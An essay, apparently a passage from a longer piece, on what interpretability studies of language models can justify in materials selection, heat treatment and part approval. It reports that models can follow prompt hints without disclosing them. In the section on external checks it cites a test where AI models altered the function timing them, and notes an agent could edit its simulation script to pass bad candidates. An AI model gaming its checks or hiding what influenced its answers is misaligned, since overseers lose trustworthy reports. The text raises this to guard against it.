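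Written reasoning may be unreliable because models can leave out what influenced their answers. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* describes experiments by Turpin and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues in which models frequently followed a hint in the prompt without mentioning it. An engineer can include such a hint by accident, for example by naming the alloy the company already uses.

*Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026) tested whether changes that should not matter affect a language model's confidence in its answers to physics problems. One problem asks for the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 m/s and also mentions the floor area of the laboratory. Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 36 joules whether the area was 10 or 80 square metres, but the probability it assigned to that answer was nearly two-thirds lower with the larger area. The study counted confidence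 as affected if it fell by about 40 percent or more. By that measure, irrelevant details or changes of unit affected the model's confidence on half of 140 sets of problems.

Mishra and colleagues then tried to predict which sets were affected. They scored each predictor by its chance of ranking an affected set above an unaffected one, where guessing gives 0.5. A classifier that read the model's written reasoning scored 0.599, and a probe on the model's hidden states scored 0.760. A simple measure of the model's uncertainty about its next token scored 0.727, and 135 sets are too few to tell whether the probe is better. The test measured confidence in an answer given straight after the prompt, so it doesn't show whether the floor area would still matter once the model had written out a calculation.

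The largest effects came from irrelevant numbers close to the right answer, such as a torque of 6.9 N·m in a problem whose answer was 6.928. Materials prompts often contain such numbers. If the prompt for the 218 MPa steel lists another specimen at 220 MPa, that value could influence the answer without appearing in the derivation. The researcher can test for this by replacing 220 with 350 and checking whether the answer or its probability changes.

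## Deciding what an interpretability result permits in engineering work

A company might want to know whether its engineers can use a language model to choose materials, such as a steel for a hot, loaded bracket. An engineer there might receive a study reporting that a model's hidden states track the effect of grain size on strength. The engineer should ask, in this order, which model and version the researchers examined, which constraint they tested, which simpler explanation they excluded, whether an intervention confirmed the finding, and whether it held on new materials. A bad answer to an early question can make the later ones irrelevant.

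### Five questions for the reviewer

A name such as "Llama 3" covers models of several sizes, each with a base version and one trained to follow instructions. The reviewer needs the exact version, the prompt format and the numerical precision. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) stored each weight of the largest models in 4 bits instead of 16 so the models would fit in memory. A company running the 16-bit version would get slightly different hidden states. If the company uses another model, it can use the study only to decide what to test.

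The engineer can answer the second question by listing the job's requirements and marking the ones the study tested. The bracket might need a yield strength of at least 200 MPa and a limit on creep, both for a particular processing route. Buehler's result on 39 of 40 laws concerned the direction of a change, with the law supplied in the prompt, so the engineer would mark none of the numerical limits.

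A simpler explanation for a model's accuracy can lie in the data as well as the prompts. In *Clever Materials*, Jablonka (2026) trained conventional machine-learning models to predict from a material's chemistry who published it, in which journal and in what year. A second model used only those predictions to estimate the material's properties. It identified the most heat-resistant tenth of a set of porous crystals with 90.1 percent accuracy, compared with 92.3 percent for a model that used the chemistry directly. For the most efficient tenth of perovskite solar cells, the second model reached 90.0 percent and the chemistry-based model 89.9 percent. For battery capacity, the second model did no better than always predicting the average.

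These accuracies should be compared with that of a model that put no materials in the top tenth, which would be right about 90 percent of the time. Jablonka instead used random guesses in the right proportions, which would be right about 82 percent of the time, and notes that the effect depends on the metric. We can therefore learn little about either model from the solar-cell figures. The method is still useful, because language models learn from the same literature and could use the same shortcut.

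Another check is to repeat the whole analysis on networks with random weights, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends. The title recalls a brain-scanning experiment in which careless statistics appeared to show activity in a dead fish. The probability of getting such a result from a random network is estimated as

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

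With 99 random networks, p is 0.01 if none matches the trained model and 0.10 if nine do. A low p-value rules out random computation, but a trained model that only compares the numbers in the prompt could also produce one.

Whether the study needs an intervention depends on what the company will rely on. If it plans to read band gaps from hidden states with a probe, as Venugopal and colleagues did, the probe is a measuring instrument, and its accuracy on new compounds matters more than whether the model uses the same information. If the company will act on the model's own answers because the model supposedly applies the right physics, the reviewer should expect an intervention on similar questions. Buehler's interventions covered 12 matched cases, too few to represent a company's whole range of alloys.

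For the last question, Jablonka recommends splitting the data by research group and by date instead of at random. The engineer may have an even better test in the company's unpublished measurements, which can't have been in the model's training text. If the model is wrong about half the time when predicting which of two of these alloys is stronger, the study's result on published steels is of little use for this job.

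### Moving to another model or version

Tsatsos tested how well probes that detect harmful requests work on later versions of a model. For each of four base models, Tsatsos trained a probe and applied it unchanged to two successors, the developer's chat model and a reasoning model trained on text written by DeepSeek-R1. The direction separating harmful from harmless prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probe's AUC, its chance of ranking a harmful prompt above a harmless one, changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the first set of prompts.

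An old probe can often still separate the two groups after the direction rotates. If the direction rotates by 30 degrees and nothing else changes, the old probe still captures cos 30°, or 87 percent, of the distance between the groups. For the reasoning models, it kept between 88 and 98 percent.

The result is encouraging for reusing a materials probe on a model's direct successor, but it may not carry over. A probe that must predict a strength within 10 MPa has less room for error than one that sorts prompts into two groups. Tsatsos also describes earlier failures. Directions found in one model did not generalise to models with a different base, and a sparse autoencoder trained on a base version of Gemma reconstructed the chat version's hidden states poorly.

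A product can also change models without changing its name. Berkeley Lab's *New MatterChat Model Helps AI to See the Language of Science* (2026) describes a system in which a trained "bridge" connects an open-source language model to a model of the forces between atoms. The design is modular, so the developers can easily upgrade the components. If they replace the language model with an unrelated one, earlier studies of the old model's hidden states no longer apply to the system.

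Outsiders can't read a closed model's hidden states, but they can test hypotheses from research on open-weight models. For example, if a study finds that a small model mainly compares the two numbers in a prompt, an engineer can give a closed model prompts in which number comparison leads to the wrong answer. This tests whether the closed model makes the same mistake, but not whether it makes it for the same reason.

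Even closely related models can have different weaknesses. Dong and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra had nearly the same average score on 200 alloy tasks, 67.2 and 67.7 percent. But Sol scored higher on 69 tasks and Astra on 70, and their scores on the same task differed by 8.9 percentage points on average. Some of that difference is random variation between runs, but it would still be risky to infer one model's weaknesses from the other's.

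A closed model can also change while a project is under way. Venugopal and colleagues gave four GPT models the same band-gap task repeatedly over 18 months, with data up to December 2025. They report the largest deviation from each model's mean error:

| Model | Mean RMSE (eV) | Largest deviation | Deviation in eV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned GPT | 0.84 | 13% | 0.11 |
| GPT-4 | 1.3 | 9% | 0.12 |
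| GPT-3.5 | 2.4 | 19% | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o | 1.9 | 43% | 0.82 |

The GPT-4o figure comes from a change to the service on 20 November 2024. Without it, the range would be 9 to 19 percent, and some of that may be randomness in the models' answers. But users could not prevent the change, and a 0.82 eV shift in error matters when the useful range for a solar cell is only about 0.5 eV wide. Venugopal and colleagues advise reporting the exact version and the date of each test. For work that needs stable results, they suggest open-weight models with frozen parameters.

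### From short questions to design tasks

Interpretability studies mostly use short prompts with one answer. An engineer is more likely to give the model a design brief, a literature search tool and a calculator, which makes new kinds of mistakes possible. In one of Dong and colleagues' tasks, an agent (a model that can use tools) looked up how far a casting alloy called LM25 cools below its freezing point before it solidifies. It then applied those values to LM6, which has a different composition and cooled under different conditions. A study of how the model represents solidification in a short question wouldn't reveal that mistake.

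A literature search and calculation tools also raised scores only modestly on parts of 20 problems that both models had failed, from 17.8 to 19.4 percent for GPT-6 Astra and from 15.2 to 19.4 percent for Claude Fable 5.1. Neither model solved any problem completely. Because Dong and colleagues had selected these parts for their low scores, a second attempt without tools would probably have improved the scores a little too. Both models did worse with tools on the cases that required a choice between options.

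Long tasks are also a problem for probes, because the information they read may move or change as the text grows. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes perform poorly on long contexts and multi-turn conversations. The model's answers may also change during the task. Dong and colleagues asked Astra to predict the tensile strength of an aluminium composite and to revise its prediction as it received measurements of the structure. Its predictions went from 445 to 435 to 430 MPa, close to the true value of 431.3 MPa, and then back to 445 MPa. A probe applied at the third step could have given a good impression of the model, even though its final prediction was as inaccurate as its first.

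A study meant to support design work should include some complete design tasks, with the same tools and documents the engineer will use. The researchers could check the model's hidden states at several points, particularly just after it receives a search result and just before it makes its recommendation.

### Checking the answer instead of the model

One objection to using interpretability results in engineering is that engineers care about the material and can check it directly. A program can test in a fraction of a second whether the charges in a formula balance. A simulation can estimate whether a crystal is stable. A tensile test can measure an alloy's strength, which doesn't depend on whether the model that suggested it understood anything or on what researchers find in the model's hidden states.

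For many properties this objection is right. Dong and colleagues describe a case in which Claude Fable 5.1 predicted that an alloy would survive 3,000,000 load cycles at a stress of 200 MPa, about four times the reference value of 740,000. A test at 20 cycles per second would expose the error in just over ten hours. Investigating the model's hidden states would probably take weeks and still wouldn't give the fatigue life.

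Other tests take years. Power plant designers often want to know how a steel will behave over 100,000 hours, which is more than 11 years. A pipe that heats up and cools down once a day goes through about 11,000 cycles in 30 years. The time it spends hot adds to the damage, so a test that runs the cycles faster doesn't reproduce the same damage.

Laboratories shorten creep tests by raising the temperature. A common rule, the Larson-Miller relation, treats two tests at the same stress as equivalent if they have the same value of

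T × (20 + log₁₀ t)

where T is the temperature in kelvin and t is the time to failure in hours. By this rule, 100,000 hours at 600 °C correspond to about 4,400 hours, or six months, at 650 °C. But the constant 20 is only a typical value, and the rule fails if a different physical process takes over at the higher temperature.

Simulation has limits too. *The AlphaFold moment for materials is not any time soon*, a forum post, points out that eight orders of magnitude separate the forces between atoms from the fracture of a centimetre-sized part, and that most real materials are disordered and full of interfaces. An atomistic simulation can help rule out an unstable crystal, but it can't directly show that a bracket will last 11 years. The lead developer of MatterChat, quoted by Berkeley Lab, also says the cost of traditional simulations is prohibitive when researchers want to screen large numbers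 of materials.

Supporters of interpretability can reply that engineers sometimes have to act before a decisive test is available, and that an external check finds one error at a time, while knowing the cause helps predict others. For example, a model that ignores the unit after a grain size may misread every grain size given in millimetres. *Artificial Intelligence in Materials Science and Engineering* (2026), a review, similarly argues that internal features cannot reliably inform design until researchers understand how they relate to measurable properties.

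Engineers need other evidence when tests are slow, but a language model's hidden states contain no measurements of the steel. At best, they show that the model applied a suitable creep law, and the engineer would still need the right constants for that alloy.

The second part is stronger, but methods that take less work can find some of the same errors. Restating the grain size in other units, for example, would reveal the unit error. To add anything, interpretability would have to predict errors that such tests miss, and the probe in Mishra and colleagues' physics study did not clearly outperform a simple measure of uncertainty.

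Researchers should use external checks first for formulas, crystal stability, strength and other properties they can calculate or measure quickly. Looking inside the model is easiest to justify when the model produces too many answers to check, or when a wrong answer would take years to show up.

The check must also be independent of the model. *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a test by the evaluation organisation METR in which AI models altered the function that measured their running time. A materials agent that can edit its own simulation script could likewise make a bad candidate pass. Preventing the agent from editing the script is a simple remedy.

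### Has a finding changed a materials decision?

A brief search in October 2026 found no documented case in which a finding about a language model's internal states changed a decision about a material. The search was not exhaustive, and companies may not publish such cases.

The nearest examples use conventional machine learning. Wang, Sose and colleagues (*Experimentally validated Inverse Design of FeNiCrCoCu MPEAs*, 2025) combined predictive models with an evolutionary algorithm to design alloys of iron, nickel, chromium, cobalt and copper. They made and tested the alloys, which had the single crystal structure they expected. Virginia Tech (2025) presents the work as demonstrating what explainable AI can do for materials design. However, the compositions appear to have come from the predictive models and the search algorithm, so the case doesn't show that an explanation changed which alloys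 the team made.

In *Transforming machine learning model knowledge into material insights*, Tao, Yang and colleagues converted what their models had learned into rules for designing the phases of superalloys, which are alloys for very hot parts such as turbine blades. Other researchers can apply such rules without the models. A similar approach could work for a language model if researchers found a relation in its hidden states that metallurgists could write down and test.

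### Ranking candidates before simulation

Suppose a company has 10,000 candidate compounds, of which 200 would meet its needs, and can afford to simulate 500. Choosing at random would find about 10 good ones. If the model's top 500 include 60 good ones, the company finds six times as many for the same money. The simulations will catch the model's false positives, so it matters little here why the model ranked a compound highly.

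The company needs evidence from a trial on compounds whose properties it already knows but the model has not seen. It should also use the same version of the model throughout, or the scores of the first and last candidates will not be comparable. A probe may rank compounds better than the model's written answers do, as it did for band gaps in some models, and the same trial can show which to use.

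The main danger is that the 9,500 compounds nobody simulates include the other 140 good ones. That is about 1.5 percent, so simulating 100 of them at random would find only one or two. Interpretability could suggest which ones to simulate instead. If a study found that the model treats every oxygen atom as having a charge of −2, for example, the company could spend those 100 simulations on rejected peroxides, where that assumption is wrong.

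### Proposing a heat treatment

The bracket's steel needs grains between about 29 and 32 micrometres to meet both its strength and creep limits. When the engineer asks a model for a heat treatment that will produce them, the size of the model's error matters. Across 75 quantities in Dong and colleagues' alloy tasks, the median prediction was off by a factor of 1.59 for the best model and 2.12 for the worst.

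If the treatment is meant to give 30-micrometre grains but the grain size is off by a factor of 1.59, the grains will measure about 19 or 48 micrometres. With the constants used earlier, steel with the finer grains would creep about 150 times as fast as the 100-micrometre steel, far above the limit of 40 times. Steel with the coarser grains would have a strength of about 177 MPa, below the required 200 MPa. This is only a rough guide, because the benchmark covered other alloys and many kinds of quantity, but it suggests that a typical error would violate one requirement or the other.

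The proposal is therefore a starting point for a trial. The engineer can heat-treat a few small samples, measure their grains and strength within days, and adjust the temperature or time.

Interpretability could help an engineer divide the testing budget. If the model's hidden states change with the strength requirement but hardly at all with the creep limit, the engineer has a reason to start the slower creep tests early. That evidence would have to come from the model that made the proposal, run on the full brief.

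### Approving a part for service

Approval requires measurements on the actual material, made by the actual process and tested under conditions close to those in service, with enough specimens to show how much the results vary. If 29 representative specimens all pass, the engineer can be 95 percent confident that at least 90 percent of such parts would pass. Raising that share to 99 percent requires 299 specimens with no failures. For creep, the engineer also has to justify any extrapolation from shorter or hotter tests, and may need to inspect the part regularly in service.

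An interpretability result can't replace any of this, even if it provides good answers to all five of the reviewer's questions. It describes how a model reached its recommendation, but the part may still contain a casting defect that no prompt mentioned.

Interpretability could be more useful after a failure. If a bracket cracks and the investigation traces the design to a model that confused two heat treatments, the company will want to know which other designs contain the same error. Engineers could start with every design in which the model compared similar treatments. If the model is open-weight and the company kept the exact version and prompts, researchers could also look for the internal state associated with the confusion and use it to decide which parts to inspect first.

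The October 2026 search did not cover standards or regulators, so it does not show whether any of them accept evidence from a model's hidden states. A company that hopes to use such evidence to gain approval should ask the approving body before paying for the study.
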